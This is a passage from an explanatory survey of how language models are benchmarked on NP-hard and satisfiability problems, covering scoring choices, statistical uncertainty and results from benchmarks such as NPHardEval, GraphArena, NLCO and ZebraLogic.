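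Their main measure also requires a valid solution for every solvable instance. Always replying "solvable" therefore scores zero, and the best fixed reply is "unsolvable", which scores the 30.7% mentioned earlier. Llama-3.3-70B falls from 62.9% when only the verdict is graded to 8.5% when solutions are also required. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite falls from 76.3% to 24.9%, and from second place to tenth.

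Even with a floor of 30.7%, overall scores can hide large differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored 39.5%. GPT-OSS-120B got 95% of the unsolvable instances right but only 15% of the solvable ones, so it was probably calling most instances unsolvable whatever they contained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 38% of the unsolvable instances right and 40% of the solvable ones. Solvable and unsolvable instances need separate scores because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was more than twice as accurate on the solvable ones, where always answering "unsolvable" earns nothing.

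### Unreadable and unfinished replies

A reply can also fail because the grading program can't find an answer in it, or because the model reaches its length limit before giving one. Most benchmarks count both as wrong. Pati and colleagues capped replies at 16,384 tokens, and Kimi K2.6 reached the cap on 163 of the 329 instances. It scored 35.9%. Without the cap, its score could have been anywhere from 35.9% to 85.4%, depending on how many of the unfinished replies would have ended in correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.7%, and 56 of its failures were replies that the grading program couldn't read.

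Counting replies that ran out of tokens as wrong is reasonable for measuring what a user would get under the same limits. It is harder to defend for measuring reasoning, especially when the limits differ between models. Jiang and colleagues allowed each model the most tokens its provider permitted: 8,192 for the standard version of DeepSeek-V3.2, 30,000 for Grok-4.1-Fast and 64,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running out of tokens accounted for 12.6% of all infeasible results.

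Designers can be more lenient. *NPHardEval* allows up to ten tries and records a failure only if none gives a readable answer. The *failure rate* is the share of a task's 100 instances on which this happens:

$$FR = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} F_i}{100}$$

where F_i is the number of failures at level i. If a model garbled half of its replies at random, ten tries would all fail only about once in a thousand instances, so the failure rate would be close to zero.

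The answer format can also affect accuracy. In 2023, Claude 2 had a failure rate of 26% and a weighted accuracy of 44.5% on the simple task of sorting a list and then finding a number in it. When the prompt included worked examples of the same difficulty, the failure rate fell to 6% and the weighted accuracy rose to 67.1%. Some of the gain must come from learning how to write the answer, though some may come from learning the method.

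Lenient grading can also change a ranking. When models could run code, Pati and colleagues asked them to submit their answers through a special command. If a model didn't use it, the grader looked for an answer in its final message. GPT-5.5 came first with 80.9%, but 67 of its correct answers were found this way. Without them, it would have scored 60.5% and come third, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

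### How many instances are enough?

A score is an estimate from a sample of instances. If a model solves a share p of n independent instances, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side. For the 329 instances of Pati and colleagues, the standard error is at most 2.8 percentage points, so a score near 50% is uncertain by five or six points either way.

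The success rates on Li and colleagues' benchmark come from 1,000 instances. Qwen2.5-7B-NP's rate is 1.6 points higher than o3's, with a standard error of about 1.2, so its first place could easily be luck. The 30-point difference in their average ratios is far too large to be luck.

Jiang and colleagues use 2,150 instances in each tier. GPT-5.1's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 is more than three standard errors in feasibility and about two in exact optimality, which is borderline. These figures treat the two models' results as independent, but both models attempted the same instances, so comparing them instance by instance would usually be more precise.

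Results from a single difficulty level are much weaker evidence. *NPHardEval* has ten instances per level of each task. Seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 89%, and even a model that fails all ten might solve a quarter of such instances in the long run. A fall from seven correct at one level to five at the next is therefore no evidence of a breaking point. Pati and colleagues have only one or two instances of some problem types, and they advise readers to treat success on these as proof that a model can solve such a problem, not as a success rate.

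The average score depends on the mix of problems, even with many instances. The twelve models averaged 61.1% on Pati and colleagues' 102 graph-construction instances and 29.0% on the other 227, or 39% overall. With equal numbers of the two kinds, the same models would average 45%.

### Which measure for which question?

| Question | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model satisfy the rules? | Feasibility rate | How often an arbitrary answer would be feasible |
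| Can it find the best answer? | Exact-optimum accuracy | Whether the reference values are proved optimal |
| How good are its answers overall? | Ratio to the optimum, with zero for infeasible answers, or a performance profile | The feasibility rate |
| How large are its errors when it obeys the rules? | Mean log gap over feasible answers | The feasibility rate, and results on instances that all the models answered feasibly |
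| Is it better than a simple program? | Ratio to a named heuristic, with values above 1 allowed | How close the heuristic comes to the optimum |
| Can it tell whether a solution exists? | Verdict accuracy, separately for solvable and unsolvable instances | The score of the best fixed reply |
| At what size does it begin to fail? | Accuracy at each size | The number of instances, an interval and the share of unfinished replies |

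## What have the main benchmarks found?

In 2023, language models almost never produced an optimal tour or meeting schedule when they had to work one out in text. By early 2026, the best reasoning models gave an optimal answer to about nine in ten small instances, drawn from 43 kinds of optimisation problem, and to about six in ten larger ones. These results come from benchmarks with different problems, instance sizes and scoring rules, so it is hard to say how large the improvement is.

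### The 2023 drop from NP-complete to NP-hard

*NPHardEval* has nine tasks, each with ten difficulty levels and ten questions per level. In the yes/no colouring task, for example, the networks grow from 6 points and about 6 lines at level 1 to 15 points and about 24 lines at level 10. The designers tested twelve models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which were among the strongest at the time, down to small open models such as Mistral-7b. All twelve are long out of date, but the conclusion the designers drew from their scores is still worth testing.

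| Tier | What the model had to find | Average weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | The position of a number in a sorted list; the fewest edits that turn one string into another; the shortest path between two points | 0.24 |
| NP-complete | Whether a short enough tour exists; whether a given number of colours is enough; the best knapsack selection | 0.25 |
| NP-hard | The shortest tour; a valid colouring; the best meeting schedule | 0.02 |

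The designers concluded that models do worse as the complexity class rises, with a marked decline at the NP-hard tier. The average there fell to 0.02, a statistically significant drop from both of the other tiers. But the average did not fall between P and NP-complete, where theory would predict the biggest drop.

The form of the answer explains the pattern better. Two of the three NP-complete tasks were true-or-false questions, while every task in the top tier required the model to write out a whole tour, colouring or schedule. If the three NP-complete tasks count equally, guessing at random on the two true-or-false tasks and scoring zero on the knapsack would give an average of about 0.33 on that tier, which is more than the twelve models scored.

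The scores of individual models make the same point. The table gives weighted accuracy on the standard ten levels.

| Task | Tier | Answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen-14b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a tour this short? | NP-complete | True or false | 0.140 | 0.416 | 0.627 |
| Find the shortest tour | NP-hard | A tour | 0.082 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Are this many colours enough? | NP-complete | True or false | 0.733 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
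| Colour the network | NP-hard | A colouring | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.209 |
| Pack the knapsack | NP-complete | A selection | 0.187 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Mistral-7b beat GPT-4 Turbo by a wide margin on the true-or-false tour question, yet it never found a shortest tour, so it probably wasn't better at reasoning about routes. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.140 is far below what random guessing would achieve. A model can score that low if it keeps giving one answer when the other is usually right. The knapsack problem is in the NP-complete tier, but its scores resemble those of the top tier because it required models to select items. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4 Turbo made real progress on it.

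Answer format probably doesn't fully explain the gap. GPT-4 Turbo also had to write out a path in the shortest-path task, which is in P, and scored 0.629. Its much lower scores on tours and knapsacks could therefore reflect a real difference in difficulty, although the instances also differ in size and wording. A clean test would pose the same instances in both formats.

The colouring task in the top tier wasn't really an optimisation problem either. In the example that *NPHardEval* prints, the network has six points and four lines, and the prompt allows four colours although two are enough. No point has more than two neighbours, so if the points are coloured one by one, in any order, there is always a colour free for the next one. GPT-4 Turbo's printed reply gives the same colour to both ends of three of the four lines, and its explanation wrongly treats points 1 and 3 as neighbours. The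 model failed because it misread a list of four connections, not because of the complexity of graph colouring.

### Graph problems in 2024: often feasible, rarely optimal

*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on ten graph problems. For each one, the model has to name the points that make up its answer, rather than reply true or false, and a program checks first whether the answer follows the rules and then whether it is optimal.

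Checking the solution itself, as well as its size, catches answers that are right by accident. In one example, the task is to find the largest group of researchers who have all written papers with one another, and the right answer is a group of four. DeepSeek-V2 found it, while GPT-4o found a valid group of only three. Llama3-8b named four people who had not all co-written papers, so a grader that checked only the group's size would have marked its answer correct.

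Four of the ten problems are in P:

- finding the common neighbours of two points
- finding the shortest route between two points
- counting the separate pieces of a network
- finding the two points that are furthest apart, whose distance is the network's diameter

The other six, which Tang and colleagues label NP-complete, include the travelling salesman problem and the largest-group problem from the example. The networks are parts of real ones, such as airline routes, friendships on social media and molecules. Each problem has 500 small and 500 large instances, for 10,000 in all. Even the large instances have only 10 to 20 cities for the travelling salesman problem and 15 to 30 points for the largest-group problem.

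The table gives the percentage of optimal answers for four of the ten models, and its last column gives the percentage of answers that were at least feasible.

| Model | P, small | P, large | NP-complete, small | NP-complete, large | NP-complete, large: feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 7.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 6.3 | 53.4 |
| Llama3-70b | 61.2 | 31.6 | 36.8 | 4.7 | 45.0 |
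| Llama3-8b | 28.5 | 9.4 | 20.2 | 1.9 | 24.1 |

The gap between the two kinds of problem is better evidence than the drop in *NPHardEval*, because the answers have the same form throughout. Two of the problems in P, counting a network's pieces and finding its diameter, also use networks of the same sizes as three of the NP-complete ones. One likely reason for the gap is that each listed problem in P has a short textbook procedure that gives the exact answer, while the short procedures for the others give only decent answers. Tang and colleagues observed that the models usually resorted to greedy methods on the NP-complete problems, taking the best-looking option at each step.

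Problems in P can also become very hard for a language model as the network grows. On the diameter problem, the share of GPT-4o's answers that broke the rules rose from 16% on networks of five points to more than 80% on networks of thirty. A network of thirty points has 435 pairs, and the diameter depends on the shortest route between each pair.

Tang and colleagues also compared the models with three kinds of simple program on the NP-complete problems: one that picked a feasible answer at random, a greedy one, and one that used an approximation algorithm, such as Christofides' method, whose tours are never more than 50% longer than the shortest. GPT-4o usually beat the random answers but rarely beat the approximation algorithms. It was about as good as the greedy program on small networks, as one would expect of a model that mostly reasons greedily, but worse on large ones.

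Tang and colleagues see language models' occasional wins over simple programs as a hint that the models could serve as an alternative kind of heuristic. That seems generous, since the programs run in a fraction of a second and usually do better. The comparison is more useful as a measure of the models' ability. When a 2024 model gave a feasible answer, it was typically about as good as the answer from a few lines of code.

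Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt large instances of three problems several times. The attempts were either independent, with a program picking the best one, or sequential, with feedback on earlier attempts. The model broke the rules less often, but its share of optimal answers rose noticeably only for counting the separate pieces of a network, a problem in P.

### What the hardest level contained in 2025

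The Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge, published by Yang and colleagues in 2025, was the first of these benchmarks to include several reasoning models. It has generators for 25 NP-complete problems, but the published results cover only the 12 that the team considers core. For each problem, each model attempted 90 instances at each of ten difficulty levels, or 10,800 instances in all.

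DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score, 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by o3-mini with 0.51 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.49. GPT-4o scored 0.24 and GPT-4o-mini 0.14. DeepSeek-R1 led on seven of the 12 problems. These models are now well behind the best, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how far ahead reasoning models already were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception, since Yang and colleagues ran it as an ordinary model and it still did better than the reasoning model o1-mini.

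At level 10, accuracy fell to around 10% or less almost everywhere, apart from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on common superstrings. The calibration described earlier would lead one to expect this, so the low scores are less informative than the settings that produced them:

| Problem | Level 1 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables, 5 clauses | 80 variables, 80 clauses |
| Three-colouring | 5 points, 8 lines | 30 points, 80 lines |
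| Vertex cover | 4 points, choose 2 | 40 points, choose 20 |
| Bandwidth | 3 points, limit 2 | 8 points, limit 2 |

(A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every line in the network. The bandwidth problem is to arrange the points in a row so that no two connected points are further apart than the limit.)

The 3-SAT formulas always have as many clauses as variables, a clause density of 1, which is far below the hard region around 4.27. By the formula given earlier, a random formula with 80 variables and 80 clauses has about 28 billion billion satisfying assignments on average. Even a random assignment satisfies about 70 of the 80 clauses.

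If a variable appears only with a negation, or only without one, it can be set to satisfy all of its clauses without making any other clause harder to satisfy. Those clauses can then be removed, which often leaves other variables that appear in only one form. Andrei Broder, Alan Frieze and Eli Upfal showed in 1993 that repeating this step almost always solves large random formulas up to a density of about 1.63 clauses per variable.

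The models nevertheless did very badly on these formulas. Most of those that Yang and colleagues ran through online services fell from at least 80% accuracy at level 1 to almost zero at level 10. DeepSeek-R1 declined most slowly, but also ended at 15% or less. These formulas require hardly any search, so the models more likely failed because they lost track of 80 clauses while working through them in text.

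The bandwidth instances are small enough to solve by trying every possible order. Eight points can be arranged in a row in 40,320 ways, which a computer can check almost instantly. Yang and colleagues found that all the models did about equally well on this problem, and suggest that none of them was familiar with it.

The team also counted the tokens that the models wrote. On 3-SAT, DeepSeek-R1 typically used 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for a correct solution, while GPT-4o stayed below 2,000 at every level. For DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of tokens first rose with difficulty and then fell. The fall suggests that on the hardest instances the models stopped searching early instead of continuing until they reached their length limit.

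DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning supports this. On a vertex-cover instance with 40 points, it wrote that checking every line would take too long and guessed at the structure instead. Another time, it suggested that the points used in a worked example in the prompt might also solve the new instance, although the two networks were unrelated. It also concluded several times that one point had many connections and should be in the cover. These excerpts were selected from failed attempts, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

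Token limits also contributed to the low scores of the smaller open models. QwQ-32B often reached its limit of 7,500 tokens before finishing.

### Three sizes of 43 problems in 2026

Jiang and colleagues released their benchmark, NLCO, in February 2026. It has 6,450 instances covering 43 optimisation problems, including routing, packing, scheduling and network design, with 50 instances of each problem at each of three sizes (small, medium and large). The model has to return the solution itself, without running code.

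The team took most of its data from standard libraries such as TSPLIB and shrank it, for instance by sampling 20 points from a network of 200. A language model then turned each instance into an everyday story, such as a delivery firm planning its rounds, and a language model also confirmed that the story had not changed the problem. The numbers may appear as prose, as a table or in a data format. The questions run from 190 words to more than 10,000, so the longest test careful reading as much as optimisation.

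The table gives the percentage of feasible answers, followed by the percentage of optimal ones.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 / 91.6 | 97.5 / 76.8 | 95.4 / 60.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 / 90.9 | 98.0 / 72.8 | 95.5 / 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 / 89.0 | 96.7 / 70.4 | 93.2 / 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98.7 / 88.2 | 96.8 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 54.1 |
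| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard | 93.4 / 72.1 | 86.1 / 47.7 | 78.5 / 31.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 70.4 / 38.7 | 58.1 / 17.5 | 48.9 / 7.8 |

The best models rarely broke the rules, even in the large tier. From the small tier to the large one, Gemini 3 Flash's feasibility fell by 3.4 points and its optimality by 30.7. In 2024, the best models broke the rules on nearly half of the large NP-complete instances in *GraphArena*.

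Jiang and colleagues took their reference solutions from specialised solvers and describe them as optimal or near-optimal, so some answers counted as optimal may fall slightly short of the true optimum.

DeepSeek-V3.2 can run with or without a long chain of thought, so comparing its two modes isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. With reasoning turned on, its share of optimal answers in the large tier rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, and it wrote nearly five times as many tokens. NVIDIA's much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano rose from 4.0% to 38.2%, with about six times as many tokens.

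Models that wrote more than others, however, did not reliably give better answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 40% more than GPT-5.1 in the large tier and found fewer optimal solutions. Jiang and colleagues also counted how many instances each model solved within a given number of tokens. With more tokens, the number of feasible solutions rose quickly and levelled off, while the number of optimal solutions rose more slowly and stayed well below it. Extra text apparently helps a model satisfy the constraints before it helps the model find the best solution.

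Average token use rose from tier to tier for every model, with no sign of the decline that Yang and colleagues saw. NLCO's largest instances may not be hard enough to cause that decline in these models, or averaging over 43 problems may hide one on a few of them.

Some kinds of problem were much harder than others. Jiang and colleagues classify their problems by the kind of thing the model has to choose, the main family of constraints, the overall patterns that a valid solution must follow, and the form of the objective. The table gives the percentage of optimal answers over all three tiers, broken down by the kind of choice and the form of the objective.

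| Group | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *By what the model chooses* | | |
| Sets | 94 | 95 |
| Whole numbers or yes/no choices | 75 | 78 |
| Graph structures, such as routes | 58 | 62 |
| *By objective* | | |
| Quadratic: the value depends on pairs of choices | 83 | 85 |
| Linear: the value is a plain sum | 77 | 80 |
| Bottleneck: the value is that of the worst part | 56 | 59 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that graph structures are hard because the model must keep the whole structure consistent, while it can often make other choices one at a time. They also note that with a bottleneck objective, a single mistake in the worst part can determine the value of the whole plan.

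The difference in objectives doesn't fully explain the gap between linear and bottleneck problems. The standard version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gave feasible answers to 89% of the linear problems but only 68% of the bottleneck ones. The objective doesn't affect whether a plan is feasible, so the bottleneck problems in this benchmark must also have rules that are harder to follow, or longer descriptions. The two groups contain different problems of different sizes, so without matched instances we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the objective.

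The rise from 7.2% in 2024 to 60.9% in 2026 is not a reliable measure of progress, because the problems and their sizes differ. QwQ-32B's results offer a rough link between 2025 and 2026. It scored 0.30 on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, about half as much as the leader, DeepSeek-R1. In NLCO's large tier it found 19.6% of the optimal solutions, about a third as many as Gemini 3 Flash. The best models had therefore probably pulled further ahead of QwQ-32B within a year. The true change may well be larger than these ratios suggest, since the 7,500-token limit held QwQ-32B back in the earlier test.

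### Building a tour one city at a time

*GraphDecisionBench* (Yang, Zhang and Zhao, October 2026) tested models on far larger travelling salesman instances, with 76 to 225 cities. These are complete TSPLIB instances with proven optimal tours, so the reference values are certain. The model picks one city at a time from a list of options and can't change an earlier choice, whereas the earlier benchmarks had it write out a whole tour.

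The benchmark mainly tests "System One" models, which choose from a list of options without writing out their reasoning. The name alludes to psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation. The main example is Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice along with probabilities. For comparison, Yang, Zhang and Zhao also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and GPT-6 Astra with a medium amount of reasoning.

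Each model built its tours in two ways. In one, it could choose any unvisited city. In the other, it could choose only among cities proposed by four simple fixed rules, one of which always proposes the nearest. The table gives the average optimality gap over ten instances.

| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Jev, free choice | 59.7% |
| Random choice among the rules' proposals | 43.9% |
| Jev, choosing among the proposals | 25.9% |
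| Always the nearest city | 25.9% |
| "Return reserve", another of the fixed rules | 15.6% |
| Classical algorithm | 5.8% |

When Jev could choose freely, it did worse than a program that picked at random from the proposals. With the proposals, its tours were only as good as those of the nearest-city rule, so it added nothing to what the best rules could do alone. The small open model Decider-2B did far worse with free choice. Its gap was 583%, meaning its tours were almost seven times the shortest possible length.

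The proposals improved the average result of GPT-5.4 without reasoning on three of the benchmark's four optimisation problems, but not on the travelling salesman problem. When GPT-6 Astra chose freely, it had much smaller gaps than the System One models on all four problems, and the proposals made its average worse on each. This is probably because the fixed rules sometimes leave out the best move, which hurts a strong model more than a weak one. But the proposals also add information and change the choices that follow, so Yang, Zhang and Zhao don't claim to know the cause.

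The results don't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from reasoning, since the two are different models. Small differences between models also mean little, because each model had only one run on each of ten instances per problem.

The other three problems help rule out some explanations for the weak results. In one, the model divides the points of a network into two groups to maximise the total weight of the lines between the groups, where each line counts as +1 or −1. Every decision has only two options, yet Jev's divisions scored zero on average, no better than leaving all the points in one group. Having too many options therefore can't be the main difficulty.

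In another test, the model picks two people in a network from whom a message should spread as widely as possible. The general problem is NP-hard, but these instances are again easy, because a network of at most 150 people has no more than 11,175 pairs. Yang, Zhang and Zhao found the best pair by trying them all. GPT-6 Astra also found a best pair in all ten networks, while Jev fell 53% short of the best spread on average in the eight networks it completed.

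*GraphDecisionBench* also includes 800 simple questions about networks of 8 to 12 points, which help to distinguish misreading a network from failing to optimise over it. GPT-5.4 without reasoning always recognised whether two points were connected, but it counted a point's neighbours correctly only 91.4% of the time. When asked whether removing a point would split the network into more pieces, it was right 75% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Such errors could spoil a tour or a colouring before any search began, much as they did for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. GPT-6 Astra answered all 800 questions correctly, so its remaining errors on the optimisation problems are unlikely to come from trouble reading small networks, although the networks in those problems are much larger.

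## Are instances that are hard for solvers also hard for language models?

Benchmark designers who set difficulty by clause density or a solver's running time assume that instances that are hard for solvers are also hard for language models. That is reasonable if models answer by searching. A model that tries values, finds contradictions and backtracks has more work to do, and more chances to make a mistake, on an instance that needs a long search. But if a model guesses from the look of the formula, there is no reason to expect it to make more mistakes on instances that take a solver more work.

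Researchers often measure that workload by counting *conflicts*, the dead ends a solver reaches before it finishes. On the unsatisfiable four-clause formula from earlier, the solver reaches two conflicts, one when it sets x to false and another when it backs up and sets x to true.

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, can decide 3-SAT by backtracking in a written chain of thought. They constructed a transformer that does this, so the proof does not show whether models trained in the usual way do the same.

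### Random formulas with up to ten variables

The best-known evidence for the assumption comes from two rounds of tests by one team. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo and five other models about 6,000 random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables. They wrote each formula both as a raw list of clauses, in which [-3, 1, -4] means "not variable 3, or variable 1, or not variable 4", and as a menu puzzle, with variables as dishes and clauses as diners. For example, if Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, he is happy with any order that includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model had to find an order that made everyone happy, or report that none existed.

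GPT-4 Turbo did well at low and high densities, but its accuracy fell to about 10% near the phase transition, where solvers are slowest. The other models did badly there and did not improve at higher densities. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, repeated the test with newer models on about 5,000 formulas. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 all dropped to about 10% in the hard region and did better on both sides of it. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones.

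The team also counted the satisfying assignments of each formula. Most models were more accurate when a larger share of the possible assignments satisfied the formula, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share.

The dip in the middle looks like a solver's running time turned upside down, but formulas this small barely test a solver, because ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments and a computer can try them all in an instant. The transition is also very blurred at this size. The dataset has unsatisfiable formulas at densities as low as 2.6 and satisfiable ones at densities as high as 11.

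A model that never searches could show the same dip by using two shortcuts. By the expression given earlier, a random ten-variable formula with 20 clauses has about 71 satisfying assignments on average, so 7% of blind guesses succeed, and a model that satisfies the clauses one by one will often do much better. With 80 clauses, at most 2.4% of formulas have a solution, so a model that calls every long formula unsatisfiable is nearly always right. With 43 clauses, near the transition, a formula has about three solutions on average, and neither shortcut works. Hazra and colleagues suspect that models do associate long formulas with unsatisfiability, and they saw GPT-4o assign values greedily without ever backtracking.

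Their results on 2-SAT, the easy version with two variables per clause, suggest the same thing. Random 2-SAT formulas switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at a density of about 1, but stay easy for solvers throughout. Most of the models still did worse near that density. The amount of search required can't explain this, but a shortage of solutions could.

R1 behaved more like a solver. In its chain of thought it picked a variable, worked out what followed, and backtracked when it reached a contradiction. It also made clerical errors, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses, and it often stopped before it had covered every case. A solver has less work to do at high densities, but R1's token use stayed high there because it kept trying new approaches before concluding that a formula had no solution.

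### Logic puzzles and the conflict count

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, using the number of conflicts itself. It uses 1,000 generated logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, what they drink, and so on. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and a model gets credit only if it fills in every cell correctly.

Some puzzles need no guessing. In one with three houses, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second house, which leaves the third. Harder puzzles require assuming something and checking whether it leads to a contradiction. To measure how much of this each puzzle requires, Lin and colleagues ran the solver Z3 on it 32 times and averaged the number of contradictions, called conflicts.

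Most models struggled with puzzles that caused more than about 20 conflicts in the Z3 solver. Accuracy, shown in the table in per cent, also fell as the number of possible grids grew.

| Model | Under a thousand grids | A thousand to a million | A million to ten billion | Over ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
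| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The token counts fit the assumption even better. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Its token use levelled off above about 30 conflicts, as if it had reached a limit.

This is the strongest evidence that puzzles requiring more work from a solver are also harder for a model, because the full grid is hard to guess and both accuracy and effort vary with the number of conflicts. But puzzles with more conflicts also tend to be bigger. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has 36 cells to get right, while one with two of each has only four. A model that never searched but made a mistake every few cells would show a similar decline in accuracy. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to compare puzzles of the same size with different numbers of conflicts.

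### Longer formulas and the habit of answering "satisfiable"

On larger formulas, the dip that Hazra's team found disappears. For *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) generated 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Formulas near 4.26 were the hardest for the solver MiniSat, as expected. Most of the language models kept answering "satisfiable" at every density, so their accuracy was high at 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards, even though the densest formulas are easy for a solver. GPT-5 did answer "satisfiable" less often as density rose, but its answers changed much more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas.

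The second easy region therefore appears only if a model tends to answer "unsatisfiable" when a formula is long. Several of the models in the 2024 tests by Hazra and colleagues didn't, even with ten variables. Models also do poorly on unsatisfiable instances in other tests. On *SATBench*, which turns formulas into story puzzles and sets their difficulty by the number of clauses, the best model, o4-mini, got 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles right, where guessing would give 50%.

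To remove density as a clue, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs of formulas. For each pair, they took an unsatisfiable formula with a density from 3.5 to 4.0 and made it satisfiable with a small edit, such as negating one variable in one clause. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both formulas right, so always answering "satisfiable" scores 0% and random guessing would score 25% on average.

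Most non-reasoning models scored below 20% on pairs with 25 or more variables. That is worse than random guessing, because a model with a fixed preference for one answer gives it to both formulas in a pair. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished, so the second figure is very uncertain.

GPT-5 did well on 2-SAT pairs with up to 50 variables, so the problem that is easy in theory was also easier for the model, a rough match with solvers. But the prompts were probably also much shorter, because 2-SAT formulas have shorter clauses and need far fewer of them to become unsatisfiable. The pairs also can't be used to tell whether the amount of search matters, because the formulas in a pair match in size and density but may take a solver different amounts of work.

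### Two kinds of impossible formula

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tried to vary the solver's work while keeping density nearly constant. The formulas come from a puzzle about networks. Each line in the network is either on or off. Each point is labelled odd or even, and the number of its lines that are on must match the label. Every line that is on touches two points, so the counts at all the points always add up to an even total. The puzzle therefore has no solution if an odd number of points are labelled odd, as in a triangle whose three points are all labelled odd.

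Logicians call these Tseitin formulas. A point with three lines takes four clauses to describe, so a network in which every point has three lines gives a density of about 2.67. Verma used two shapes of network:

- **Ladders** have two rails joined by rungs. A solver can work from one end to the other, and at any stage only a couple of lines connect the finished part to the rest.
- **Expanders** are networks whose lines join points more or less at random. However a solver divides one into two large parts, many lines run between them, so it has to keep track of many undecided values at once.

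Resolution, the proof system that standard satisfiability solvers rely on, needs exponentially long proofs for expanders but only polynomially long ones for ladders. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose needed a median of 5,550 conflicts on expanders and 117 on ladders. The ratio of the averages was 51 for Glucose and ranged from 32 to 227 for five other solvers.

Verma then asked three language models for a verdict on 60 formulas of each kind, along with two sets of random formulas for comparison. None of the models writes a long chain of thought before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

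| Formulas | Solution exists? | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density about 3 | Yes | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Expander | No | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder | No | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, density about 6 | No | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Ladder minus expander (unrounded) | | +20 | −32 | +17 |

If instances that are hard for solvers were also hard for language models, every gap would be clearly positive. Two of the three were positive, though Mistral's could be chance, and Llama 4's was large and negative. The gap over all three models was 1.7 points, well within chance, but that figure combines large effects that cancel out. The shape of the network apparently affected the answers, but in no consistent direction. Density was no better at predicting which formulas would be hard for the models. The random formulas at density 6 were the easiest unsatisfiable ones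 for the solver but the worst or nearly the worst for every model.

Verma also checked whether a reasoning model writes more on formulas that are harder for a solver. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote a median of 9,998 tokens on ladders and 8,385 on expanders, although expanders are harder for the solver. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it wrote somewhat more on expanders, but the difference could be chance. These medians leave out replies that hit the limit. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, which are easy for a solver, all 28 replies that contained a verdict had used up the smaller limit.

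### Renaming the variables

Another of Verma's tests used the pigeonhole formulas from earlier, which state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. For each n from 3 to 7, Verma made 15 copies of the formula in its standard encoding, with the variables renamed and the clauses shuffled. The copies for each n have the same logical content, and their shortest resolution proofs are the same length.

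Llama 3.3 correctly judged every standard version of the pigeonhole formulas unsatisfiable, but got only 6.7% of the shuffled copies right. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and 6.7% of the copies. Shuffling doesn't change the logic, so Llama 3.3's perfect score on the standard versions can't have come from reliably working through it. The model may have recognised the usual layout of a well-known formula, but Verma doesn't claim to have shown this. On satisfiable formulas made to resemble the pigeonhole ones, Llama 3.3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" 18.8% of the time, against 2.1% on comparable random formulas. This is some evidence of recognition, but the effect is much smaller. The renaming test also used only five base formulas.

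### How much the density-matched test settles

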